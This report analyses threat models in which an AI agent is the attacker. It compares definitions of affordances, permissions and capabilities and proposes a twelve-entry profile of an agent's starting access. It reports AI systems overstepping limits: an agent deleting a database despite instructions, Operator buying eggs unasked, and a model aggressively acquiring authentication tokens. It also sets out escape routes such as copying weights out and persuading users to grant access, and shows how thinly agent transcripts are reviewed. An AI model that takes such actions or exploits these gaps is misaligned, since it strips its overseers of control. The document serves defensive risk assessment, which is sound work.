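# What an AI system starts with: access, permissions and resources in threat models where the AI is the attacker

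## Background: attackers, AI agents and threat models

A threat model is a written account of who or what could cause a harm, with what resources, by which steps and against which defences. Banks, software companies and armies use threat models to decide how to spend a limited budget for protection. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes threat modeling as a form of risk assessment that models both the attack and the defence of a particular thing, such as a computer, an application or a piece of data. The threat actor is whoever or whatever carries out the harmful steps. For most of the history of computer security, the threat actor was a person or a group of people. Now that language models can operate computers, researchers also write threat models in which the AI system itself is the threat actor. They have to ask what the AI has to work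 with at the start, as security analysts have long asked about human attackers.

Official definitions of attackers are still written with humans in mind. NIST's definition of an adversary, reproduced in *appendix c glossary of terms*, covers individuals, groups, organisations and governments. NIST's guide to risk assessment, as summarised in The Art of Service's *Threat Source and Event Identification*, puts software failure with broken equipment under "structural" sources of harm, a separate category from adversaries. An AI system that breaks into a server fits neither category well, because it is software that has presumably gone wrong, but it takes the same steps as an intruder.

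### Why analysts list resources separately

Suppose a burglar who can pick an ordinary lock wants the silver from a particular house. Without a key, he needs tools, ten quiet minutes at the door and a night when the neighbours are out, and the scratches he leaves on the lock may give him away later. With a key, he needs none of this. His skill and intent are the same in both cases, but the householder needs mostly different defences. A stronger lock will stop a burglar who has no key, or at least send him to another house. It won't stop one who has a key, so the householder would do better to change the lock, find out who else has a copy and put the silver in a safe. The householder couldn't choose between these defences using a threat model that recorded only the burglar's skill and intent.

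For this reason, analysts often give the attacker a resource profile, which lists the labour, money, time, tools, knowledge and access the attacker has at the start. This is also practical, because defenders can count the credentials an attacker holds but can only guess at the attacker's intentions and skill.

Threat models do not always separate an attacker's resources from its capability. NIST's guide, as The Art of Service summarises it, describes adversaries by their capability, intent and targeting. It has no separate heading for resources, so an analyst who follows it will probably count money and access as part of capability. The glossary of NIST's Special Publication 800-53 comes closer to separating them in its entry on the "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for a patient and well-funded attacker. The entry describes an adversary with "sophisticated levels of expertise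 and significant resources", which together allow it to create opportunities.

A resource profile describes an attacker at a particular moment, which the analyst has to choose. Suppose a burglar without a key befriends the cleaner and borrows hers. If the threat model begins when he arrives at the house, the key is part of his resource profile. If it begins a month earlier, he has charm and free time but still has to obtain the key, and the householder has a month in which to notice. An AI system's starting position is its resource profile at the moment the threat model begins.

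### From language model to agent

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes what comes next, a small piece at a time. Its output depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers learned in training. The weights are stored in files that people can copy like any others, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model. An instance is the model running on one task. Many instances can share one loaded set of weights, so a provider doesn't need to load a separate copy for each task.

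Inference compute is the computing power used to run a trained model, as distinct from the computing power used to train it. More inference compute allows more instances of a model to run. It can also improve the work of a single instance. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers let models spend extra computing power on intermediate steps before a final answer, with particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science.

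A model alone only turns text into more text. To make it an agent, engineers write an ordinary program around it, often called a scaffold or harness. The harness sends the model a task and a description of the available tools, such as a web browser or a command line. When the model's output contains a request in the right format, for example to list the files in a folder, the harness carries out the request, adds the result to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The loop continues until the model produces a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on time or cost. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from chatbots by what users can delegate: an agent can use external tools, inspect files, run commands, and create or change documents and code, over many steps, without a person directing each one.

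The agent also needs a host machine, which is the computer that runs its commands. That machine's files, software and network connection are all potentially within the agent's reach. Other computer systems mostly refuse unidentified users, so the agent also needs credentials, which are passwords, keys or digital tokens that identify it as an authorized user. An agent that answers a manager's email may well use the manager's own token, in which case the mail server cannot distinguish the agent from the manager. OpenAI's "dots", launched in September 2026, are an example of a product that combines the parts of an agent. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) presents them as agents for "ongoing responsibilities". *OpenAI 年度发布会最全总结* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, reports that each one has its own cloud computer, working environment and browser, keeps working while the user is away,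 and can also operate the user's own environment if the user allows it.

The model is thus one component of the system that acts. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, adopt a definition of an AI system that includes its weights, databases it can search and certain kinds of prompts. Two systems with identical weights can differ greatly in how they can affect the world.

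AI agents are in wide use. OpenAI's two agent products, Codex and ChatGPT Work, had more than 35 million weekly users by the end of September 2026 (IT之家, *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景*, 2026), up from the 10 million reported in July (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates*, 2026). In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above a billion dollars reported scaling AI agents, compared with 22% at smaller ones.

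### Loss of control

People who write these threat models most want to prevent loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system. Stix and colleagues reviewed existing definitions of the term and found no consensus. Some authors apply it only where there is no clear path back to control, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not require the loss to be irreversible. Some have in mind a system far beyond human intelligence, but the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". Usage in other industries is of little help, since the term can refer to a skid in the car industry.

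The resources an AI system would need depend on how loss of control is defined. A broad definition might include an agent that runs unsupervised on a company's servers for a weekend before engineers switch it off at some expense, which could take very few resources. Permanent loss of control over a system that many people are trying to stop would take far more, and a threat model that ends with this outcome has to explain where those resources came from.

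Bengio and colleagues place loss of control among the risks from malfunctions and treat malicious use as a separate category. The distinction determines whose resources an analyst lists. When a criminal uses an AI model to write fraudulent emails, the criminal is the threat actor, and the model belongs in the criminal's resource profile, along with the stolen address list. In a loss-of-control scenario, the AI system is the threat actor and has its own resource profile. Calling it an actor does not imply that it has malice or a mind. Stix and colleagues consider two kinds of trigger, misalignment (roughly, a system pursuing something its developers did not intend) and ordinary malfunctions, and they expect that ordinary malfunctions might still occur occasionally even if researchers solved the alignment problem. With either trigger, the damage depends heavily on what the system can access.

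### How far the comparison with a human attacker goes

Each item in a human attacker's resource profile has a rough counterpart in the way people deploy an AI agent.

| Resource | Human attacker | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Accomplices, hired specialists | Instances, as many as the inference compute allows |
| Money | Savings, a sponsor | A spending limit, a payment account that a user has connected |
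| Time | The hours or months before someone notices | The length of a run before the task ends or a person stops it |
| Tools | Lockpicks, malicious software | A browser, a command line, a place to run code |
| Knowledge | Floor plans, tips from staff | What the model learned in training, and the files and messages within its reach |
| Access | A key, a stolen password | Credentials, a network connection, the host machine |

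AI researchers have their own terms for much of the right-hand column. They use "affordances" to mean, roughly, the ways a system can affect the world, and "permissions" to mean the authorisations to use them.

The most useful part of the burglar example also applies to AI. A model that can only answer questions in a chat window is like the burglar without a key, and the same model with an administrator's password on a hospital network is like the burglar with one. The model's skill and tendencies are the same in both cases, but the harm it could do and the precautions that make sense are completely different. Stix and colleagues distinguish "intrinsic" factors, which are a system's capabilities and propensities, from "extrinsic" factors, which the setting supplies. They concentrate on the extrinsic factors because researchers' understanding of the intrinsic ones is still limited, and the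 householder who counts keys is reasoning in the same way. They also warn that a highly advanced future system might manipulate a poorly informed user into granting it more than it started with, much as the burglar might borrow a key.

A burglar brings his own tools, and the householder can only guess what they are, but the defender usually gives an AI agent most of its resources. A company connects an agent to its mail server, for example, because the agent could not do its job otherwise. This makes the agent's starting access and resources unusually easy to find out, at least in principle, since much of the information is in configuration files and account records, and the company can change them in an afternoon. However, every restriction also limits the agent's work, since an agent that cannot open the mail cannot answer it. Stix and colleagues recommend the old security rule of least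 privilege, under which each user of a system gets only the permissions that the task requires, and they accept that someone has to weigh the benefits of wider permissions against the risks. In practice, a full list of what the agent has may be hard to assemble, because one company trains the model, another writes the harness, an employee connects the calendar and the company card, and quite possibly none of them has ever seen the whole list.

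Labour also works differently for an AI attacker because the attacker can be copied. A gang grows by recruitment, and each recruit has to learn the plan, wants a share and might talk to the police. A second instance of a model needs only more inference compute, and it has the same skills as the first. An analyst therefore learns little from a headcount without also estimating how much computing power is available and who controls it. Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10% of Codex users already manage three or more agents at the same time at some point each week. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in the capacity to run agents at 4.6 times in a year.

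Copies of one model also tend to share its faults. A situation that leads one instance into harmful behaviour may well do the same to the others, whereas the members of a gang differ in nerve and loyalty, which detectives exploit. But two instances on separate tasks have no information about each other's work unless some channel connects them, such as a shared folder. Unlike a human attacker, the same AI threat actor can also run in a second place if a copy of its weights ends up on somebody else's hardware, and switching off the original does not stop it there.

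Much of the work in an ordinary break-in goes into getting in, and many defences, from front doors to login pages, exist to make that hard. An AI agent starts inside, logged in on a machine that the defender owns or pays for. People expect it to open files and run commands all day, so harmful steps may look much like its job. Security staff have a closer comparison than the burglar in the insider, an employee or contractor who misuses access that the employer granted, like the cleaner in the house example.

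A cleaner who works in someone's house has a bank account, a phone and a home that the householder doesn't control, and if she is dismissed she keeps everything she has learned. An AI agent may have nothing comparable. If its deployment gives it no foothold elsewhere, and it has not moved its weights or some other asset out, then shutting down the host machine and cancelling the credentials ends the run. An AI system can thus start with more access than most intruders ever get, yet have no resources outside the environment it runs in. A threat model in which such a system goes on to do harm in the wider world has to include the steps by which it got out.

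## Affordances, permissions and capabilities: what each term means

Someone who asks whether an AI agent can send email might want to know whether the model is competent to write and send a message (a capability), whether the agent has a working mail account (an affordance), or whether its user allows it to send anything (a permission). The terms are easy to separate in simple cases, but the main documents that use them define them differently, which affects what an analyst records as the system's starting position.

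### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2023) defines affordances as the resources and opportunities in a system's environment through which it can influence the world. Its usual example is internet access. Sharkey and colleagues wanted the term partly because they thought the distinction between training and deployment was an imperfect guide to risk. A model that learns by interacting with the live internet may have dangerous affordances before it is released.

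Sharkey and colleagues then divide capabilities by the affordances each kind presupposes. Absolute capabilities are everything useful that a system could do given any set of affordances. Contextual capabilities are what it could do with the affordances it has now. Reachable capabilities also include what it could do with further affordances it could obtain from its present situation. A chatbot whose weights sit in cold storage has the absolute capability to hold a conversation, but it has no contextual capability to do so until someone loads it. To illustrate reachable capabilities, Sharkey and colleagues imagine that GPT-4 cannot add two six-digit numbers unaided. If it can browse the web, addition is still a reachable capability, because it can find and use an online calculator.

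Let C(A) be the set of things a system could do with a set of affordances A, and assume that adding affordances never removes an ability. Suppose the system starts with A₀ and could come to have A₁, A₂ and so on by its own efforts.

- Contextual capabilities = C(A₀)
- Reachable capabilities = C(A₀) ∪ C(A₁) ∪ C(A₂) ∪ …
- Absolute capabilities = the union of C(A) over every possible A

So a system's contextual capabilities are a subset of its reachable capabilities, which are a subset of its absolute capabilities. If an engineer gives the system a browser, its contextual capabilities grow, its reachable capabilities may grow too, and its absolute capabilities stay the same.

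A list of the tools an agent has at the start describes A₀, and therefore only its contextual capabilities. The harm it could do in a long scenario depends on its reachable capabilities. Sharkey and colleagues describe a dangerous system whose only connection to the outside is a terminal where researchers type to it. The system can do almost nothing there except produce text, but if it is capable enough, it might persuade the researchers to give it internet access. In that case, its reachable capabilities were large from the start. A less persuasive system at the same terminal would have the same starting affordances but much smaller reachable capabilities.

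The definition of absolute capability has a weakness, because "any set of affordances" includes access to other AI systems. On this definition, a weak model that can pass its questions to a much stronger one has nearly all the stronger model's abilities. Stix and colleagues describe capability as what a system can do when people prompt it as well as possible and give it sufficient resources, which is more practical but leaves open how much is sufficient. A claim about capability is therefore hard to interpret without a list of the tools and prompts that the testers supplied.

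The boundary between knowledge and tools is also odd. Sharkey and colleagues count certain prompts as part of the AI system, so an engineer who puts a hacking tool's manual into the system's standing instructions changes the system's absolute capabilities. If the manual is instead on a website that the system can open, access to the website is an affordance. The danger is about the same either way, so it matters little whether a threat model lists the manual under capabilities or affordances, as long as it is listed.

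A system's behavior also depends on its propensities, meaning which of its possible actions it tends to take. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of GPT-3.5, which usually declined to write harmful content but could do so, as users showed by tricking it into complying.

### Permission and deployment context

Sharkey and colleagues cover permissions under "guardrails", not in a separate category. These guardrails include rules that require a system to ask a person before it goes online, spends money, runs code or starts new instances. Guardrails are one of several things that determine a system's affordances. The others are how widely people distribute the system, which tools and interfaces they connect to it, and whether it learns from live interaction.

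Two years later, Stix and colleagues kept this definition of affordances and added two terms. Permissions are the authorisations a system has to use its capabilities through its affordances. The deployment context is what people use the system for and where. A system that only transliterates old documents for an army's archive poses very different risks from one that takes part in targeting, although both are used in a military environment. They call a context high-stakes if a malfunction there would probably have severe effects and would be likely to spread because of features such as complexity and short reaction times. Their examples are critical infrastructure, the military, and AI research itself. They would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the safeguards.

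Stix and colleagues work through an example in which an AI system manages someone's inbox. The proposed affordances are the mail infrastructure, read access to the calendar, the internet and the user's files. The proposed permissions are to read, send and delete emails and to download attachments. They would remove internet access, because the user can supply the necessary information, and permission to delete, because archiving is enough to tidy an inbox. They then consider how the remaining affordances and permissions could cause problems. A system that can open every file can also attach any file to a message, so they suggest limiting it to a single folder that only the user can fill, or having the user approve each message. The calendar only needs to show which hours are free.

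Even in this example, the line between affordances and permissions is blurred. "Read access to the calendar" is listed as an affordance, but the word "read" already limits what the system may do, as a permission would. An analyst could also list the calendar as the affordance and reading as the permitted use. An affordance is usually a bundle of possible actions, and the more narrowly an analyst describes it, the less is left for permissions to restrict. This does no harm in the inbox example, since Stix and colleagues examine both lists for the same dangers, but two analysts who compare their counts of permissions may be counting different things.

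Bengio and colleagues use slightly different terms in the 2026 safety report. They describe three conditions for loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity and an enabling environment, which are roughly means, motive and opportunity. They then pick out three features of the environment. Criticality is the importance of the systems the AI interacts with, such as energy grids or cloud platforms. Access covers the resources and channels through which the AI can affect the world, and permissions are its authorisations to take specific actions. They contrast a system with access to cloud computing, which might therefore create new computing resources or copy weights out, with a customer service chatbot that has no such opportunity.

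Access here is close to what Stix and colleagues mean by affordances, because Bengio and colleagues cite them for all three features.

### The European list

The longest list, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, has thirteen "model affordances and other systemic risk sources". It appears in an appendix to the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025. Independent experts prepared the voluntary Code to help companies comply with the European Union's AI Act. The Commission has confirmed it as adequate for that purpose, and its signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

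Some of the thirteen would be affordances under any definition, such as access to tools, computing power or physical systems. Others are harder to classify, such as scalability (for example, the ability to run many copies in parallel), the level of human oversight, the number of users, the balance between attackers and defenders, and a lack of explainability, which is not really a resource. The heading does not separate the affordances from the "other" items, and the glossary does not define the term. CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, gives the degree of human oversight as its example of an affordance, but under Sharkey and colleagues' definition, oversight would probably be a limit on affordances.

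The list does not include permissions under that name. Autonomy appears twice, as a capability ("to operate autonomously") in one appendix and as an aspect of oversight in another. The distinction is sensible, since an agent may be able to work alone without being allowed to, but the Code does not state it.

| | Sharkey and colleagues | Stix and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues | Samwald and colleagues (the Code) |
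|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | A guardrail that limits affordances | A separate category | A separate category | Not named |
| Running code | An affordance | An affordance in one passage, a permission in another | A permission | Access to tools is on the affordance list; skill with tools is a capability |
| Human oversight | A guardrail, where the system must ask first | Something that wide permissions reduce | Outside the three factors | On the affordance list |
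| Number of people reached | Helps determine affordances | No separate place | Partly under access | On the affordance list |
| Importance of the surroundings | Partly, as integration with wider systems | Deployment context | Criticality | On the affordance list |

Where the documents agree, the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share contributors. Charlotte Stix is an author of the first two and was in the safety report's writing group, and Yoshua Bengio chaired both that report and one of the Code's working groups. The vocabulary has spread largely within one community, so its usefulness has to be judged by how well it sorts actual cases.

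### Three awkward cases

Stix and colleagues mention a system that has permission to publish posts on a social media site but no means of reaching the site. The permission has no effect until someone supplies that affordance. An analyst should still include the permission in the starting position, because it means that one of the two decisions needed for the system to post has already been made. If an employee later connects a browser so that the system can look up train times, the system can immediately post as well, even though the employee did not consider that.

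In the reverse case, the system can open and read the site but has no permission to post. If the site's server rejects posts from the agent's account, posting is not one of the agent's contextual capabilities. It may still be reachable, because an agent with a general-purpose browser might be able to register another account. If the only obstacle is a sentence in the agent's instructions, posting is a contextual capability from the start.

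Unintended flaws are the hardest case for the definitions. Suppose the agent's host machine runs an unpatched program through which a skilled intruder could take over the whole machine. Under Sharkey and colleagues' definition, this flaw is an affordance because it is an opportunity in the environment, whether or not anyone intended to provide it. But Stix and colleagues apply their checklist to each "proposed" affordance or permission, which leaves out flaws because nobody proposes them. An organisation could answer every question about its proposals truthfully and still miss the most important item. The Code's untidy list handles this case better because it includes poor infrastructure security and vulnerability to theft of the model.

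It is also unclear whether the flaw is "available" to a system that cannot find it. If it is not, then a system's affordances depend partly on its capabilities. Sharkey and colleagues describe the two as "orthogonal", meaning that either can increase without the other. That is right for tools that people grant, since connecting a browser does not make the model more capable, but wrong for flaws. If a company swaps in a more capable model and leaves every setting alone, the new model may have ways out of its environment that the old one lacked. Sharkey and colleagues do expect capabilities and affordances to rise together in very capable systems, but their reason is that such systems are more attractive to thieves and better able to copy themselves out.

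A starting position should therefore list what people have granted separately from what the environment may contain by accident. A company can look up the first but can only estimate the second, and it should revise that estimate whenever the model changes.

### Rules that nothing enforces

Suppose an agent has a working account on the social media site, and the only thing preventing it from posting is an instruction that says "Do not post." Stix and colleagues first define permissions as what a system is authorised to do, then restate this as whether its developers have "enabled" it to use its capabilities. The agent lacks permission to post under the first definition but has it under the second, because its account still lets it post.

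They also recount two incidents from 2025 in which the difference mattered. An AI system deleted a database after people had told it not to modify the code. OpenAI had trained its agent Operator to ask before making purchases, but when asked only to find the cheapest eggs, it bought a dozen for $31. Stix and colleagues present both incidents as minor deviations, well short of loss of control, and neither seems to have involved an adversary. In both cases people had stated a rule or trained it into the model, but nothing outside the model stopped the action in time.

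An unenforced rule does not limit an adversarial actor's access. The rule works only if the model is inclined to follow it, and a threat model in which the AI system is the adversary assumes that its propensities have gone wrong. An analyst who counts the rule as a barrier is therefore assuming that the system can still be trusted to follow it. An agent that has an account and an unenforced rule limiting its use should have the same resource profile as an agent that has only the account.

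A misaligned system might still follow most of its instructions, perhaps because only some of its behaviour has gone wrong, or because open disobedience would get it shut down. Both are plausible, and the first is a good reason to write the rule, since a rule that a model follows in 99 tests out of 100 prevents a great deal of damage from ordinary malfunctions. But in a threat model, the system's tendency to obey belongs with the evidence about its propensities, and tests in which it had no reason to disobey are weak evidence about a case in which it has one. If the system obeys to avoid exposure, the monitoring and the power to shut it down are what restrain it. The rule still helps the people who monitor the system, because a social media post in the log is much easier to interpret if someone has written down that there should be none.

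Enforcement also varies in strength. A server that rejects the request is a strong barrier, at least until someone finds a flaw in it. A person who must approve each request is a weaker barrier if requests arrive every two minutes and nearly all are harmless. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists the controls that its analysis assumes when a company uses AI agents internally. People usually have to approve commands that do not begin in a pre-approved way, and they ordinarily review code that agents write before adding it to the company's own. Automated systems flag suspicious activity, and people study a minority of cases in depth. Companies have described some of these controls publicly, but others are only reasonable assumptions, so the paper requires disclosure of any reliance on a control that outsiders cannot verify.

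The same practice would suit permissions. For each permission that an agent supposedly lacks, the analyst can record what would block the agent if it tried to act anyway, and whether anyone has checked. If the only barrier is the model's own refusal, the agent has the permission for the purposes of an adversarial threat model.

### The argument for acting on a system's surroundings

The argument of Stix and colleagues for concentrating on extrinsic factors runs roughly as follows.

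1. To restrict AI systems by their capabilities, people would need to know which capabilities could lead to loss of control, which smaller abilities make them up, and how much of each is dangerous.
2. Researchers do not agree on any of this.
3. People can inspect and change a system's deployment context, affordances and permissions today, without waiting for agreement.
4. Other things equal, narrower affordances and permissions make loss of control less likely, less severe and easier to end.
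5. So people who want to reduce the risk now should narrow them, while research on capabilities continues.

There is good evidence that researchers disagree about which capabilities matter for loss of control. Stix and colleagues found that the first International AI Safety Report and the Code associate overlapping but different capabilities with it. Researchers also dispute whether a system would need to be able to copy itself. In 2025 Anthropic defined a threshold for AI research by whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, while Google DeepMind defined one by whether AI had substantially sped up AI development. These thresholds measure different things, and neither company framed its threshold in terms of loss of control. Capabilities might also be dangerous only in combination, which separate thresholds would miss. Bengio and colleagues describe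 the thresholds as difficult to assess. Sharkey and colleagues point out that behavioural tests can show that a system has an ability but can never conclusively show that it lacks one.

The Code's signatories have already committed to acting on capabilities without prior agreement, which makes the claim that people need such agreement less convincing. For the main risks, including loss of control, the Code (Samwald and colleagues) requires each company to define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. CSET points out that companies choose for themselves how much risk to accept but have to fix the criteria in advance. Two companies may therefore draw the line in different places, which is a drawback but does not prevent them from acting. The Code also takes account of a model's surroundings by requiring a company to update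 its report on the model if the model's affordances change materially, for instance through new tools or more inference compute.

The third premise is the weakest part of the argument. An organisation can inspect what it has granted, but it cannot identify unintended affordances without some idea of what the system can find and exploit. The checklist also depends on capabilities. For each affordance, Stix and colleagues ask what behaviour it would unlock "given the AI system capabilities", and whether the system could manipulate its users into granting more. They say their approach only "largely" sidesteps the uncertainty. Someone still has to decide which contexts are high-stakes. For infrastructure and the military, Stix and colleagues draw on four concrete scenarios from the literature, three of them from a single essay by Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux. Few people would dispute that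 power grids and armies are high-stakes, but that judgement rests more on common sense than on research.

Stix and colleagues raise two objections of their own. One is that limits make AI systems less useful, and that the incentive to loosen them will grow as the systems improve. Bengio and colleagues expect the same pressure on companies. This objection shows that people may give up limits, not that limits fail to work. It is also weaker for some limits than for others. The user in the inbox example loses almost nothing when the assistant archives messages instead of deleting them, but loses a good deal if it can see only one conversation at a time. Limits that barely reduce usefulness will probably survive commercial pressure for a while, and it would be odd to reject them because more restrictive limits may be dropped.

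Their other objection is that advanced systems may persuade people to grant them more access, or may get around the limits in ways nobody can foresee. This is much more serious, because the limits would then fail against the systems that most need them. How easily a limit fails depends on its kind. A rule that is stated but not enforced fails at once. A limit that a user can lift with one click fails as soon as the system can persuade that user, which is why Stix and colleagues suggest considering whether the assistant should be able to ask for more permissions. Without such requests, they think the risk of manipulation in the inbox example is low. If the server enforces a limit and only an administrator can change it, the system has to find a flaw or reach the administrator. A network connection that the machine doesn't have is even harder for the system to use, though the researchers at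 the terminal could still connect one.

The more modest conclusion is that narrow affordances and enforced permissions reduce the harm from systems that cannot yet get round them, and give people time. People still need to measure capabilities to know when these limits stop holding, but the limits make the measurement easier. Researchers have no agreed method for determining whether a model is capable enough to cause loss of control. But a company can test whether a model can get out of a particular environment, or talk a particular help desk into resetting a password, by building a copy of the environment and letting the model try. If the model succeeds, the company knows that it has that ability, though a failure is only weak evidence that a better attempt would also fail.

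### The "state of vulnerability"

Stix and colleagues doubt that the limits will last. They expect society to eventually reach what they call a "state of vulnerability", in which a sufficiently advanced AI system has, or could acquire on its own, enough resources, affordances, permissions and capabilities to cause loss of control once a malfunction sets it off. This could happen because people grant a system too much under competitive pressure, or because the system exploits weaknesses to obtain what nobody gave it.

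Stix and colleagues go on to argue that once society is in this state, most paths lead to loss of control sooner or later. Their reasoning is that nobody could show in advance that a system will never malfunction, and each change in the model, its tools or its setting brings a new chance that it will. They give no probabilities, though their conclusion depends on them. Suppose the chance of a disaster in year i, given that none has happened yet, is pᵢ. The chance of avoiding disaster for n years is then (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). With a constant risk of 1% a year, the chance of at least one disaster within fifty years is about 39%, and it approaches certainty over a long enough period. But if the risk starts at 1% and precautions halve it every year, the chance of a disaster ever happening stays below 2%. So "sooner or later" follows only if the yearly risk does not fall fast enough. The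 incentives that Stix and colleagues describe might well keep it from falling, or even raise it, but that is a claim about how people will behave, and it needs its own evidence. They do allow that testing, monitoring and control measures might prevent loss of control indefinitely.

A state of vulnerability is difficult to recognise because their definition includes what an AI "could acquire". A company might grant each of its agents very little, record every grant accurately, and still be in this state because one agent could obtain the rest by itself. The records would not reveal this, since they list only what each agent was granted.

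## What a description of an AI's starting position should contain

Without a list of the access, permissions and resources an agent has been granted, an analyst can't tell which steps an attack would still need or where defenders might catch it. The list doesn't settle what the agent might obtain later. Engineers can look up or test most of the entries if each is specific enough that it could be wrong. For example, a colleague can check "reaches these twelve addresses, tested on 3 November", but "limited internet access" could describe almost any machine.

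### Twelve entries

The entry for tools lists every tool the harness offers and the actions each one allows. A refund form allows one action, while a command line allows whatever a program on that machine can do, so no list of tools is complete for an agent that has a command line. The analyst should also mark which tools read private data and which send data out, because the danger often comes from having both. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) includes among its threats leaks that combine permitted read access with a tool that sends data out, although either might look harmless by itself.

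Network reach is the set of addresses the host machine can contact. An engineer can measure it by trying connections from inside the machine. A short list of allowed addresses may still include a site that accepts uploads.

For each credential, the analyst records which systems it opens, whether it allows changes or only reading, when it expires, and whose it is, since agents often borrow a person's login. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that existing access systems suit people with stable roles and fairly predictable habits, whereas agents may exist only briefly. Most importantly, the analyst records whether the credential can create others. Stix and colleagues describe an agent that can open cloud accounts and manage credentials, and can therefore allocate resources to itself or raise its own privileges.

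The entry for enforced permissions lists what blocks each forbidden action. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed systems for letting users set an agent's permissions. At one end of the paper's classification, only the agent's own compliance enforces the rules. Other systems have a second AI model judge each action, have ordinary program code check it, or ask the user. An analyst can use these categories directly in the profile.

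The description should record how much computing power the agent can direct, measured in the chip-hours, or their dollar value, that it can commit to jobs of its own choosing. This is easy to confuse with the computing power that runs the agent. A chatbot, for example, may use a great deal of computing power without being able to direct any. For access to weights, the description should state whether the agent can send requests to the model, read the weight files, copy them elsewhere, or change them. It should also record how many instances run at once, whether they share any channel, and whether one can start more.

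The next three entries are mostly quantities. The entry for memory and running time covers how many hours a run lasts and what survives it, such as notes in a folder that the next run will read. Money covers the spending limits per payment and per day. Contact with people covers the number and kind of people the agent can message without approval.

An agent's knowledge of its surroundings includes whatever it can read about the organisation, its security and its monitoring. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) reports that American guidance on insiders counts a "special understanding" of an organisation as a form of authorised access. An analyst can list the documents the agent can read and quiz it about where it is running and which of its actions are logged, though a low score might only mean that the agent is hiding what it knows.

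The last of the twelve items is human review. The description should give the share of actions that a person sees before they take effect, the share that a person sees afterwards, and how long afterwards. If an AI deletes a database on Monday and somebody reads the log on Friday, the review is too late to prevent that loss, although it may prevent the next one.

### One model in three deployments

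Suppose the same model runs as a customer-service chatbot for a shop, a coding agent on a software developer's laptop, and a research agent inside the AI company that trained it. The table gives a plausible profile for each. Most entries are illustrative, but the numbers for the research agent come from an AI company.

| | Customer-service chatbot | Coding agent on a laptop | Research agent inside its developer |
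|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Order lookup, refund form | Command line, file editor, browser | Command line, code repository, job scheduler |
| Network reach | The shop's order system | Most of the internet | Internal network, filtered internet |
| Credentials | One key for orders and refunds | The software developer's own logins | Accounts on repositories and computing clusters |
| Enforced permissions | The server rejects all other requests | Approval prompts that the user can relax | Vary by team; no control over access settings |
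| Computing power it directs | None | The laptop | Jobs on a shared cluster |
| Access to weights | Requests only | Requests only | Requests; files on the same network |
| Instances | Hundreds, no shared channel | One to five | About 30,000, with shared repositories |
| Memory and running time | Minutes, nothing kept | Hours, files on the laptop | Days, shared files and logs |
| Money | Refunds up to $50 | Whatever the logins allow | A computing budget |
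| Contact with people | Customers who write in | The user, and colleagues through code comments | Research staff |
| Knowledge of surroundings | Product manuals | The company's source code | Training methods, safety tests, monitoring code |
| Human review | A sample, afterwards | The user sees much of the work | About 50 transcripts a week |
| Harmful paths open at the start | False refunds, bad advice to customers | Leaking code or passwords, planting flaws in the company's software | Weakening safety research, corrupting training data, starting unapproved agents |
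| Paths that need more access | Almost everything else | Corrupting later models, copying its own weights | Copying the weights out, changing who has access |

The figures for instances and review are Anthropic's and come from *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of these. The monitors flag only one or two transcripts in every thousand, so there must be 50 to 100 million a week in total, and people read at most about one in a million. OpenAI instead compares agent effort with human labour, and its research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday.

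People are much more involved in the work on the laptop. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent and found that people typically make most decisions about what to do, while the agent makes most decisions about how to do it. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents and found that four relied at least sometimes on the user to approve actions. They found no way to set browser permissions for the fifth, a ChatGPT mode that controls a remote browser.

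An AI can follow a harmful path only when every entry the path needs is present, so one missing entry can rule it out. To copy its own weights out, an agent needs to be able to read the weight files, a connection that can carry them, and somewhere to put them. The laptop agent has the connection and perhaps the destination, but the weight files aren't on the laptop. The chatbot runs in hundreds of instances, but each can do so little that the number hardly matters for most attacks. It does matter for bad advice, which the instances can give without coordinating.

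The profile should also record whose laptop it is. If the software developer works for a rival AI company, planting flaws could affect the rival's future models, even though every entry in the column would be the same. The description "the same model" also needs checking, because the research agent may refuse less than the chatbot does. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists reduced safety filters, stronger capabilities and wider access as the differences between internal use and public release.

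### Four choices that can change the conclusion

An author has to decide whether the profile covers only the access people granted the agent or also what it could easily reach. Suppose the laptop has a forgotten file with the password to the company's customer database, which nobody gave the agent permission to use. If the profile covers only granted access, the agent needs more access before it can delete customer records, but if reachable access counts too, it can delete them from the start. Agents do pick up such credentials. NDTV quotes an Anthropic report on its model Claude Opus 4.6 that describes "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" during internal pilot use. The author should list granted and reachable access separately and record the step the agent takes to get from one to the other, because a defender could notice it.

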